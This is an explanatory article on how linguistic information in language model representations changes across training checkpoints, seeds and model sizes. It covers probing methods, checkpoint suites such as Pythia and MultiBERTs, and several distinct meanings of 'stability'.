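# Stability of linguistic information in language model representations across training checkpoints and model sizes

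## Language models, checkpoints and probes

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers for each word. These numbers contain enough grammatical information that a simple classifier given nothing else can often tell nouns from verbs or pick out people's names. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. Most probing studies examine one finished model, but a smaller number track the same linguistic information through training, and from small models to large ones, to find out how stable it is. "Stable" can mean several things. The most important distinction is between a stable probe score and a stable encoding, because training can rearrange how a network stores a property while the score barely changes.

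### From text to vectors

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Before the first layer, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or, for rare words, fragments. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much-studied family of open models that use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. The Pythia tokenizer splits "She can open the can" into five tokens.

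The model then looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector doesn't depend on context, so in Pythia both occurrences of "can" start with the same one. Each layer then updates every vector. Its attention part mixes in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. By the end of the first layer, the two vectors for "can" differ because different words precede each occurrence. The term "representation" means the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer.

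The 70M model in the Pythia paper has 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, while the 12B model has 36 layers and vectors of 5,120. M and B stand for millions and billions of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The 12B model computes 37 vectors for each of the five tokens above, counting the starting vector, or nearly a million numbers for all five.

### Pretraining, checkpoints and seeds

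Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from raw text by predicting tokens that the training program hides from it. Pythia models predict each token from the ones before it. For BERT, an older model from Google, the program masks or replaces about 15% of the tokens, and the model predicts the originals using the words on both sides. The text has no grammatical labels, so models learn grammar because it helps them predict tokens.

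Training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts all the weights to raise the probability the model gives to the correct tokens. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights after a given step. Researchers can load the checkpoint from step 1,000, for example, and probe the model as it was at that point in training.

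The seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run. It fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the data, so two runs with different seeds end with different weights even when they share the same architecture, settings and source text. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, note that their software shuffles whole documents and then packs them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed also changes which documents sit next to each other. For one model size, they therefore released six further runs, three that vary only the data and three that vary only the initial weights.

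### Training a probe on one sentence

Suppose a linguist tags "She" in the example sentence as a pronoun, "can" as a modal verb, "open" as a verb in its base form, "the" as a determiner, and the last "can" as a singular noun. The probe has to reproduce these tags from the model's vectors.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, whose method much of the later work follows, run the sentence through the model and collect each token's vectors from all layers. The probe first blends them into one vector, a weighted sum

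$$h = \sum_l \alpha_l h_l,$$

where $h_l$ is the token's vector at layer $l$ and the weights $\alpha_l$ are part of what the probe learns. It then multiplies $h$ by a matrix $\theta$ that has one column for each possible tag. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers and the tag scheme has 51 tags, so this matrix has 768 × 51 = 39,168 entries. The result is 51 scores, which a standard function (the softmax) converts into probabilities that add up to one.

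The probe's probabilities are poor at first. If it gives "singular noun" a probability of 0.1 for the final "can", its loss on that token is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Training adjusts $\theta$ and the layer weights to reduce the loss, which is about 0.1 once the probability reaches 0.9. The language model itself does not change. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues repeat these adjustments over about 116,000 training sentences, for at most 30 passes, and stop early if the loss on a separate set of sentences no longer falls. They also add a penalty for the probe's complexity, which they need for a measure called codelength.

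This probe is linear, so it can only weight the numbers in a vector and add them up. A good score therefore means that the property is fairly accessible in the vectors, but a more powerful classifier might still find a property on which this probe scores badly. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) instead averages the vectors of all tokens in a sentence and trains a separate probe for each layer, so its scores do not measure quite the same thing as scores from the probe described above.

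Most studies that follow the Müller-Eberstein method report macro-F1. For each tag, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions of that tag that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all tags. If 50 of 1,000 tokens belong to names, a probe that always answers "not a name" is right on 95% of tokens. Its F1 is 0.97 for "not a name" but 0 for "name", so its macro-F1 is 0.49. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose macro-F1 for this reason. However, a rare tag with few examples counts as much as a common one, which can make the score unstable.

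### The seven usual tasks

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probe for nine properties, including part of speech. The PolyPythias study uses seven of them, leaving out question answering and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another).

| Task | What the label records | Example | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The word's grammatical class | "can" as a modal verb or as a noun | 51 |
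| Syntactic dependencies | The word's relation to the word it depends on | In "She opened the can", "She" is the subject of "opened" and "can" is its object | 36 |
| Named entities | Whether the token begins, continues or lies outside a name, and the type of name | In "Marie Curie moved to Paris", a person and a place | 18 types of name |
| Coreference | Whether the token belongs to an expression that shares its referent with another one | "Anna" and "she" in "Anna said she was late" | 2 |
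| Semantic tags | The word's category of meaning | "no" and "without" both express negation, though one is a determiner and the other a preposition | 69 |
| Sentiment | Whether a film review is positive or negative | "A dull, lifeless film" is negative | 2 |
| Topic | The mailing list that a message came from | A message about goaltenders, from a hockey list | 20 |

The label counts come from Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, and all the texts are in English. Some of the tasks are easier than their names suggest. The dependency probe has to label the relation ("subject") but not identify which word it is the subject of. The coreference probe only marks tokens as part of some coreferring expression. It never has to match "she" with "Anna", though such matching is most of what linguists mean by resolving a reference.

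Sentiment and topic are properties of a whole text, but here the researchers give the text's label to every token in it. For "A dull, lifeless film", the probe should predict "negative" even from the vector for "A". This is possible with BERT, because its vector for "A" can draw on the words that follow. In a Pythia model, that vector depends only on "A", so no amount of training can make it encode the text's sentiment. Scores on these two tasks are therefore a poor basis for comparing the two kinds of model.

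### The public checkpoint suites

Researchers need intermediate checkpoints to follow a property through training. Most developers release only the final checkpoint, but a few groups have published whole series.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT's 12-layer base version 25 times with different seeds, for two million steps each. They released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs, the earliest at step 20,000. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed the step-20,000 models, many tasks were already close to their final scores, so they retrained the early part of each run from its original starting weights and saved 29 more checkpoints per run, the first after ten steps. They used a slightly different corpus because the original is not public.

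Pythia covers the beginning of training much better. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps until the end at step 143,000. The models now range from 14M to 12B parameters. All sizes were trained on the same English-language collection, the Pile, in the same order, so checkpoints from the same step have been trained on exactly the same text, whatever the model size. The original suite has only one run per size. PolyPythias adds nine more seeds at each of five smaller sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), with about 7,000 new checkpoints.

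The OLMo models, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are larger and newer. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained 7B and 32B models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as Pythia was trained on, and released their intermediate checkpoints. The very start of training is again poorly covered. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, studied when models begin to prefer correct word forms. In Pythia this happens within the first 100 million tokens, but the researchers found no Olmo 3 checkpoint early enough to test it. For the 1B model of the previous generation, Ai2 later reran the start of training and released the result as *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. The rerun starts from the same weights as the official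 model but does not reproduce it exactly, because training on this scale is not fully deterministic.

The newest suite, Olmicro, is also from Ai2. *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, presents five models from 275M to 2.7B parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints, as a successor to Pythia for current architectures. Four fifths of the layers are recurrent, meaning that they carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to every earlier token. The larger models also train on more text than the smaller ones, so comparing the finished models mixes the effects of size and amount of data, which Pythia's design avoids.

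This uneven coverage limits what the evidence can show. Models trained with repeated seeds are available for BERT at one size and for Pythia up to 410M. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, left out every Pythia model below 410M because they performed too poorly. So for models that predict the next token, nearly all the public evidence on whether a result holds across seeds comes from sizes that other researchers consider too weak for their purposes. The leading commercial models of 2026 are far larger than any in these suites, and outsiders have no access to their training checkpoints, so conclusions about them are extrapolation.

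### Steps and tokens

Papers usually date events in training by step, but the amount of text in a step can vary between models. In Pythia, each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, at every model size. Step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion tokens and the final step after about 300 billion. BERT's steps are far smaller. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues estimate that 10,000 steps of their BERT training cover 133 million tokens, and the other BERT figures in this table are scaled from that estimate.

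| Step | Tokens seen by Pythia | Tokens seen by BERT (MultiBERTs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 13 million |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 133 million |
| 100,000 | 210 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 143,000 (end of Pythia) | 300 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 2,000,000 (end of MultiBERTs) | – | 27 billion |

Pythia passes 133 million tokens at about step 64. In the PolyPythias paper, van der Wal and colleagues remark that the phases of learning in Pythia fall at the same time as in BERT. This is true in steps, but by then Pythia has processed more than 150 times as much text as BERT. It isn't obvious which count is the right one, because learning depends on both the number of weight updates and the amount of text. The choice makes little difference when comparing OLMo 2 1B with Pythia, since both reach 21 billion tokens at step 10,000.

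### Why one checkpoint is a thin basis

A typical probing result comes from one checkpoint of one model but is later repeated as a finding about "BERT" or about language models. Sellam and colleagues object that this confuses an artifact, the particular set of weights tested, with the procedure that produced it. When they reran the training to produce 25 new models, the original BERT fell within their range on most benchmarks, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. A researcher with only the original checkpoint could not have known that it was unusual. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this, and chance may explain the rest.

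Reblitz-Richardson grants that the standard probing protocol works well for testing whether a model represents a property at a given point in training. It works badly for tracking change, because probe accuracy can reach its ceiling within the first few thousand steps and stay there for the rest of training, regardless of other changes in the network.

Interpretability researchers also use probes to change representations. Null-space projection, for example, deletes the directions in the vectors that a probe uses to predict a sensitive attribute such as gender. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues warn that such interventions may lose their effect when representations shift during training. If further training moves the attribute to other directions, deleting the original ones removes something else and leaves the attribute detectable.

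## Five things that "stable" can mean

A steady probe score is just one of five things that can stay the same when researchers describe linguistic information as stable.

### The five senses

The weakest claim is that a refitted probe, meaning one trained separately on each model being compared, scores the same on all of them. Because it is refitted, the probe can detect the property wherever each model stores it. Its score, usually macro-F1, measures decodability, which is how well a probe of a given kind can predict the labels.

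"Stable" can also mean that a property is equally easy to extract across checkpoints or model sizes. Two probes may reach the same F1 even though one needs more examples or more finely tuned weights. Codelength measures this difference as the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the labels and counts the probe itself as part of the message. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues divide this codelength by the codelength for the untrained model, so a lower ratio means easier extraction.

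A property can also be stable in the sense that it stays in the same directions and the same layers. A linear probe's matrix picks out a subspace, the set of directions that the probe reads. The subspace angle between two probes is 0 degrees if they read the same directions and 90 degrees if their directions are orthogonal. For depth, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use a centre of gravity, $\sum_l \alpha_l\, l$, which averages the layer numbers $l$ using the probe's layer weights $\alpha_l$. Because this is an average, a probe that draws equally on layers 4 and 8 gets the same value as one that draws only on layer 6.

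A frozen probe is trained on one checkpoint and applied unchanged to another. It tests a more practical kind of stability, which is whether an existing tool would still work after further training. A refitted probe shows whether the information is still accessible. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) ran both kinds of probe on the same series of checkpoints in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*.

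The remaining sense concerns the model itself: the same components go on using the property. Here researchers look for a circuit, which Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, define as the smallest part of the network that still produces the behaviour when they corrupt everything outside it. To test a single component, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use minimal pairs such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". They measure an agreement gap $G$, the average log ratio between the probabilities of "is" and "are". For a model that has learned agreement, the gap is positive after the singular sentence ($G^b$) and negative after the plural one ($G^s$). They then intervene on a component $C$ while the model processes the singular sentence:

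$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}.$$

To measure necessity, they replace the component's output with its average over many sentences. To measure sufficiency, they replace it with the component's output on the plural sentence. Suppose the gap is 3 after the singular sentence and −3 after the plural one. If replacing an attention head's output with its average lowers the gap from 3 to 0.6, the head is 80% necessary. If replacing it with the head's plural output lowers the gap from 3 to −1.5, the head is 75% sufficient.

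### Checkpoints, seeds and sizes

Not every sense applies to every comparison.

| What stays the same | Checkpoints of one run | Runs with different seeds | Models of different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a refitted probe | Comparable | Comparable | Comparable, but wider vectors give the probe more weights |
| Ease of extraction | Comparable | Comparable | Comparable, relative to each model's own untrained version |
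| Directions and layers | Both comparable | Layers comparable; directions only after alignment | Relative depth only |
| Score of a frozen probe | Comparable | Only after alignment | Only with a map between vectors of different lengths |
| Components that use the property | Comparable one by one | Comparable by role | Comparable by role |

Within one run, the tenth number in a vector at step 1,000 and the tenth number at step 2,000 come from the same unit of the network. Runs with different seeds have no such correspondence. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that researchers normally treat the order of a network's neurons as arbitrary. Two directions picked at random in 768 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so we would expect a large angle between seeds even if both runs had organised the information in the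 same way. Directions in Pythia 70M and 12B cannot be compared by angle in this way, because the larger model's vectors have more dimensions and a probe built for the smaller model cannot take them.

Components raise the same difficulty, because "head 7 in layer 13" identifies a specific part of one run but has no counterpart in another. Researchers can still ask whether two runs contain heads that do the same job. Tigges and colleagues also use this looser standard within a run. On one task, they found that individual heads dropped out and others took over, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Researchers who call a mechanism stable therefore have to say whether they mean the individual heads or the algorithm.

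### The PolyPythias definition

van der Wal and colleagues define stability as the change in a metric caused by changes in random conditions, and measure it as the standard deviation of that metric. The random conditions are the ones that the seed fixes, so the definition covers comparisons between seeds. Training time and model size are not random, so the paper describes change along those two dimensions separately, by following each metric over the checkpoints of each size.

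For linguistic information, the meaning of this definition depends on the metric. With macro-F1, a small standard deviation means that refitted probes score about the same across seeds. With the codelength ratio, it means that the information is about equally easy to extract. The paper's third metric is the subspace angle between one checkpoint and the next in the same run, so a small standard deviation means that the subspaces turn at similar rates. If ten runs each turned by exactly 30 degrees between two checkpoints, the standard deviation would be zero, but the runs could still store the property in ten unrelated directions. These three metrics are therefore not enough to support the claim by van der Wal and colleagues that representations "remain similar across seeds", and direct comparisons between BERT seeds found very different directions. The van der Wal paper has no frozen probes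 or circuits for the seven probing tasks.

A standard deviation can miss differences even in the probe's own predictions. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, imagine two classifiers, one correct only on the first half of the test data and the other only on the second half. Both have an accuracy of 0.5, so the standard deviation is zero, although they disagree on every example. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) describes per-point stability, which would detect this disagreement. It takes the variance across runs on each example and then averages over examples, whereas the usual measure averages over examples first and then takes the variance across runs. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the usual measure gives 0 for the two classifiers and per-point stability gives 0.25.

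Du and Nguyen also compared the standard deviation with six finer measures on BERT and RoBERTa models trained for specific tasks with 20 seeds. The measures tended to disagree more when the models were more stable, which makes it harder to rely on a single measure to show that a model is stable.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers. Every singular noun lies at (−1, 0) and every plural noun at (1, 0), and there are equally many of each. A probe trained on these points classifies a noun as plural if its first number is above 0, which gives the right answer for every noun.

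If further training then rotates all the points by 90 degrees, singular nouns move to (0, −1) and plural nouns to (0, 1). A refitted probe uses the second number instead and still scores 100%. The frozen probe still uses the first number, which is now 0 for every noun, so it gives them all the same label. Its accuracy is 50% and its macro-F1 is 0.33. The nouns are as far apart as before, but the subspace angle is 90 degrees.

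A smaller rotation can leave the frozen probe's accuracy unchanged even when the subspace angle is large. After a turn of 60 degrees, plural nouns have 0.5 in the first position and singular nouns have −0.5, so the frozen probe still classifies every noun correctly, with half the original margin. After a turn of 180 degrees, the points lie on the same line as at the start, so the subspace angle is 0, but the frozen probe is wrong about every noun.

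If we add 3 to the first number of each original point, singular nouns move to (2, 0) and plural nouns to (4, 0). The same direction still separates them, so a refitted probe only has to move its threshold from 0 to 3. The frozen probe keeps its threshold at 0, so it labels every noun plural and scores 50%.

Whether such changes matter depends on the purpose. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a measure of similarity between networks should ignore rotation and uniform scaling, and it centres the data first, which also removes shifts. By that standard, the rotated and the shifted nouns are both identical to the originals. Klabunde and colleagues report a more permissive view, that any invertible linear transformation leaves a representation equivalent because the next linear layer could undo it. The objection is that training is sensitive to such transformations.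 This debate doesn't matter for a frozen probe, because nothing adjusts the probe to undo the change.

Real changes also involve more than a single rotation or shift. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tried to repair outdated probes on small models. Undoing the rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, and nearly full recovery also required stretching the space. Researchers also cannot identify the kind of change from the scores alone. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap between a frozen and a refitted probe does not show how much of the frozen probe's loss comes from rotation and how much from lost information.

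The next change leaves the points where they started but adds random noise between −0.9 and 0.9 to the first number. Singular nouns now range from −1.9 to −0.1 and plural nouns from 0.1 to 1.9. A probe can still reach 100%, but its threshold must fall between −0.1 and 0.1 rather than between −1 and 1. Specifying a threshold ten times as precisely takes about 3.3 more bits ($\log_2 10$), so extraction is harder even though the best possible score hasn't changed. If the noise ranges from −2 to 2 instead, the two groups overlap and the best possible score falls to 75%.

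For the final change, suppose that the model stores grammatical number twice, with singular nouns at (−1, −1) and plural nouns at (1, 1). At an early checkpoint, the component that determines whether the model outputs "is" or "are" uses the first coordinate. At a later checkpoint, a different component does this using the second coordinate. The vectors are the same at both checkpoints, so no probe trained on them could detect the difference, but an intervention could. Setting the first coordinate to its average, 0, removes agreement at the early checkpoint and has no effect at the later one.

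| Change | Refitted probe | Ease of extraction | Subspace angle | Frozen probe | Component that uses the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 100% | About the same | 90° | 50% | Can stay the same if it adjusts |
| Shift by 3 | 100% | About the same | 0° | 50% | Can stay the same if it adjusts |
| Noise up to 0.9 | 100% | Harder | 0° | 100% | Same |
| Noise up to 2 | 75% | Harder | 0° | 75% | Same |
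| Switch to the second copy | 100% | Same | 0° | 100% | Different |

Something close to the last row happens in practice. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Linear probes separated the two groups well, but the models' own answers often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, mainly changed how the models used this information in their answers, though in several cases it changed the representation too. The same distinction between storing information and using it applies to grammatical properties, although authorship is not one.

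A model may also make no visible use of information that a probe can read perfectly. The following example adapts one from Ravulapalli and Chadha to nouns. Suppose the model always gives "is" a score of 0, and gives "are" a score of −2 after a singular noun and −1 after a plural one. It will always choose "is", even though a probe could read the noun's number without error from the score for "are".

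### Which senses imply which

Only one of the five senses comes close to implying another. If a frozen probe still works, the property is still decodable, because a refitted probe could use the same weights. The refitted probe might do better than before, though, so its score need not be constant. A frozen probe can also keep working when the directions change (the 60-degree turn) or when the ease of extraction changes (the smaller noise).

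Even if the directions stay the same, a shift can make a frozen probe fail, and larger noise can lower the score. Information that is equally easy to extract usually gives a similar score, but F1 counts only the probe's top choice while codelength also depends on the probe's confidence, so one can change without the other. Neither F1 nor codelength measures where the information is located.

Stability of use is separate from the four probe-based senses, because probes measure only the vectors, while use depends on what the rest of the network does with them. All four senses can hold while the model switches to other components. Use can also stay stable when a probe fails. If one layer's output rotates and the next layer's weights rotate to match, the same components do the same work, but a frozen probe trained on that output before the rotation fails. Similar behaviour doesn't establish stability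 either, since Klabunde and colleagues note that two models can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations.

If a representation is constant, a refitted probe's score will be constant too, apart from chance in training the probe. But a constant score does not imply a constant representation, as the example of the rotated nouns shows. Only measurements on actual checkpoints can show how often, and by how much, inferring a constant representation from a constant score goes wrong in real language models.

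## When linguistic properties become decodable during training

For most grammatical properties, the score of a refitted probe rises quickly early in pretraining and then levels off. Researchers have found this in BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and Pythia. They agree less about the order in which properties appear, partly because they have measured different properties in different ways.

### Early studies

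Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, published the first study of how linguistic information develops inside a language model. They trained a two-layer LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time, on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia and examined it after each of 50 passes through the data. Ordinary classifier probes scored nearly the same throughout, although the model kept getting better at predicting words, so they concluded that such probes are ineffective for studying change.

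They instead used SVCCA, which finds the directions in two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly and reports the correlation. They compared the language model with separate networks trained to predict the next word's part of speech, semantic tag or topic (the article it came from). The language model was most similar to the part-of-speech network, and that similarity settled early. Its similarity to the topic network was the lowest, took longest to settle and stayed below its similarity to a control network trained on shuffled topic labels.

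The classifier scores may be flat simply because they had already levelled off before the first measurement, which came after 227 million tokens. In BERT, most of the rise in probe scores is over by 133 million tokens, so this would have happened if the LSTM learned at a similar pace.

In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT for a million steps. ALBERT is a transformer like BERT, but all its layers share the same weights. They fitted linear probes to single layers for part of speech, phrase type, coreference and semantic roles (who did what to whom). All four scores rose together, mostly in the first 100,000 steps. The semantic role score peaked at around step 150,000 and then declined slightly, but this was in a single ALBERT run. BERT and ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, showed similar trends.

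Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more text, and tested about 62 checkpoints. On tasks such as part of speech and named entities, 97% of the improvement came within the first 20% of training. They also used minimal pairs, checking whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher score, which requires no probe. On most of these tests the model learned as fast or faster, though some phenomena took longer. This is useful support for the probing results because a trained classifier could not have produced it.

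Knowledge of facts and common sense developed more slowly. Liu and colleagues tested it mainly by having the model fill in blanks or choose the more sensible sentence. On most of these tests, the model needed more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. It improved little or not at all on many reasoning tasks. The order of learning stayed broadly the same when the researchers changed the subject matter and amount of the training text.

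### Nine tasks on 290 BERT models

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues covered the start of training in much more detail by adding their own early checkpoints to the official MultiBERTs series. For each of five seeds, they had 29 early checkpoints and 29 official ones, including the untrained model, which made 290 models in total. They trained one probe per model for each of nine tasks, 2,610 in all. To check that the two series were consistent, they continued their own training to step 40,000, where it overlapped with the official checkpoints, and the curves matched.

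Macro-F1 rises steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and more slowly after that. The steep phase ends after only 0.5% of training. The model's error on its own training task starts to fall much earlier, after about 100 steps, so BERT is already improving at predicting masked words before the probe scores move much. The tasks differ in what happens after the steep phase:

| Task | Macro-F1 in BERT |
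|---|---|
| Part of speech, topic | Above 90% of the final score by about step 10,000 |
| Semantic tags | Similar, but more variable because many of the 69 classes are small |
| Syntactic dependencies, coreference | Most of the gain by step 10,000, then a slow rise until about step 100,000 |
| Named entities | A slow rise that continues after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, natural language inference | An early rise and another small one after step 100,000 |
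| Question answering | Some improvement after step 100,000, but mostly near the 50% baseline |

Probes on the untrained models already reach a macro-F1 above 0.60 for part of speech and coreference. An untrained network still gives every word its own starting vector, so a probe can memorise that "the" is a determiner without pretraining. A high starting score also makes the 90% threshold easier to reach. If a score starts at 0.60 and ends at 0.90, then 90% of the final score is 0.81, which the probe reaches after only 70% of its total gain.

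Some individual classes also depart from the average trend. For part of speech, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that most classes change little after step 10,000, but nouns keep improving. Among named entities, numbers and times level off early, while persons and organisations improve a lot later, and events and products also improve. Among dependencies, the relations of function words settle first. Relations that involve whole clauses, such as the link between "said" and "left" in "She said that he left", take until about step 100,000. Modifiers improve most after that point.

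The researchers suggest two reasons. There are only a few dozen pronouns and determiners, and all of them appear almost immediately in training, whereas new names and nouns keep turning up throughout. Clausal relations often span many words, so they probably become decodable as the model gets better at combining distant context. The study is correlational and doesn't test either explanation directly, but results from ALBERT offer some support for the first. Chiang and colleagues measured when each input word could be recovered from the model's output vectors, and found that determiners and prepositions came first and nouns and proper nouns last.

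The timing does not seem to depend on the kind of text. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained some probes on newswire, broadcast news and magazines and tested them on conversations, phone calls and web pages. Scores were generally lower, but they still rose mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Fine-tuning, which trains the whole model on a task instead of only a probe, showed a similar pattern. For most tasks, results differed greatly between fine-tuning from step 1,000 and from step 20,000, but much less between step 20,000 and step 2,000,000. Part of speech was an exception, because fine-tuning could reach the final score even from random weights.

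### The same probes on Pythia

Van der Wal and colleagues applied this method to the PolyPythias runs, using seven of the nine tasks, and averaged macro-F1 over the ten seeds at each size and checkpoint. This extends the BERT results to models that predict the next token, and to more seeds. Scores start improving around step 1,000, rise rapidly until about step 10,000 and then stay roughly level for most tasks, except in the smallest models. Larger models score higher, but the curves have a similar shape at every size.

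Van der Wal and colleagues are inconsistent about when most learning happens. They call steps 1,000 to 10,000 the "initial" phase and steps 10,000 to 100,000 the "critical" phase. In their discussion, they claim in a heading that most improvements happen in the critical phase, but begin the passage below it by placing most learning between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Their curves show that probe scores improve most between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Confusingly, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues call that same range "critical".

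Other things do change between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions move closer to their final answers, and statistics of the weights pass through two of the four transitions the researchers identified. But accuracy on some of the questions falls during this period at every size except 410M.

How early the steep phase comes depends on whether we measure by steps, share of training or tokens. Step 10,000 is 0.5% of the way through training for BERT but about 7% for Pythia, which by then has been trained on 21 billion tokens, over 150 times as many as BERT at that step. For RoBERTa, 20% of training is about 25 billion tokens, but Liu and colleagues report that nearly all the improvement occurs within this period, so the steepest part could be much earlier.

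The match in steps between BERT and Pythia may therefore be partly a coincidence. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, starts near zero and increases during a warm-up period. BERT's warm-up lasts 10,000 steps, so the whole steep phase falls inside it. Pythia's ends around step 2,000, before most of the steep phase. A shorter warm-up might well have shifted BERT's curves to earlier steps, though none of these studies tested this.

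### Does form come before meaning?

In these results, models seem to learn grammatical form before meaning. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe syntax as quickly acquired and attribute later gains to semantics, reasoning and world knowledge. The sentiment results fit this description, as do the slow gains in factual knowledge that Liu and colleagues report.

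Other results do not show syntax becoming decodable before semantics. In BERT, topic reaches 90% of its final score as early as part of speech does, and semantic tags follow almost the same curve. Syntactic dependencies take longer than both, even though they are more purely grammatical. In ALBERT, semantic roles and coreference rise together with part of speech and phrase type. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the model develops syntactic and semantic knowledge at the same time.

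Topic information also appears late in the LSTM's training and early in BERT's, but the two studies measured different things. Saphra and Lopez compared the LSTM's whole representations with those of a network that predicts which of 100 Wikipedia articles the next word belongs to. The BERT probe only has to distinguish 20 mailing lists, and a few distinctive words anywhere in the message may be enough for that.

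Class size and how much context a label requires seem to predict the order in which properties become decodable better than the division between form and meaning. Pronouns and determiners become decodable early because they belong to small classes and the word itself usually indicates the label. Names form an open class, and decoding accuracy for them keeps improving. Clausal relations are formal properties, but they require long context and become decodable late. This account also explains why easy semantic labels become decodable early. It is an interpretation of the existing curves, however, because none of these studies varied class size and context separately.

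### Word forms and drifting embeddings

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues use newer models and different measurements to argue that form comes before meaning. To measure form, they wrote 32 pairs of sentence endings, such as "I love books." and "I love book.", and compared the probabilities each checkpoint gives to the correct and incorrect endings. To measure meaning, they took the target word's vector, which they call its embedding, and calculated its cosine similarity to the same word's vector at the final checkpoint. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

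| | Pythia | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Word-form probabilities start to change | Before 100 million tokens | No early enough checkpoint |
| Word-form preferences level off | 1–10 billion tokens | 10–100 billion tokens |
| Embeddings start to approach their final direction | Well after 1 billion tokens | – |
| Embeddings level off | After 100 billion tokens | About 2 trillion tokens |

By the time the word-form preferences level off, the models assign correct endings roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of incorrect ones. From this timing, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that morphological competence begins and matures before semantic competence.

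Both sets of dates are in tokens, so they can go on the same axis, but they don't show which kind of knowledge came first because the two methods measure different things. The probability test checks the model against English grammar, and a model can pass it at any point in training. Similarity to the final embedding compares the model only with its own end state, so it reaches 1 at the end of every run, whatever the model has learned, and stays below 1 for as long as the vectors keep moving.

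Word vectors can move without any change in meaning. Training can rotate them all together, as with the nouns in the earlier example, and leave the relations between them intact. A 60-degree rotation in two dimensions would still lower each word's cosine similarity to its old vector to 0.5. The measure also captures more than changes in meaning, because the target words are the ones from the grammar test, including "am", "books" and "her", and their vectors carry grammatical form as well as meaning.

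The length of the training run may better explain why the embeddings level off late. They do so about a third of the way through training in both models, at about 100 billion of 300 billion tokens in Pythia and about 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion in OLMo 3. We would expect this if the embeddings settle as the learning rate declines over the run. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the word-form preferences also level off later in OLMo 3 than in Pythia.

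Probe scores allow a fairer comparison of form and meaning because they measure both in the same way. In the Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues probed, macro-F1 for semantic tags and named entities, like that for part of speech, is close to its final level by about step 10,000 (21 billion tokens). A linear probe can therefore decode a good deal of semantic information from these models long before their embeddings stop drifting.

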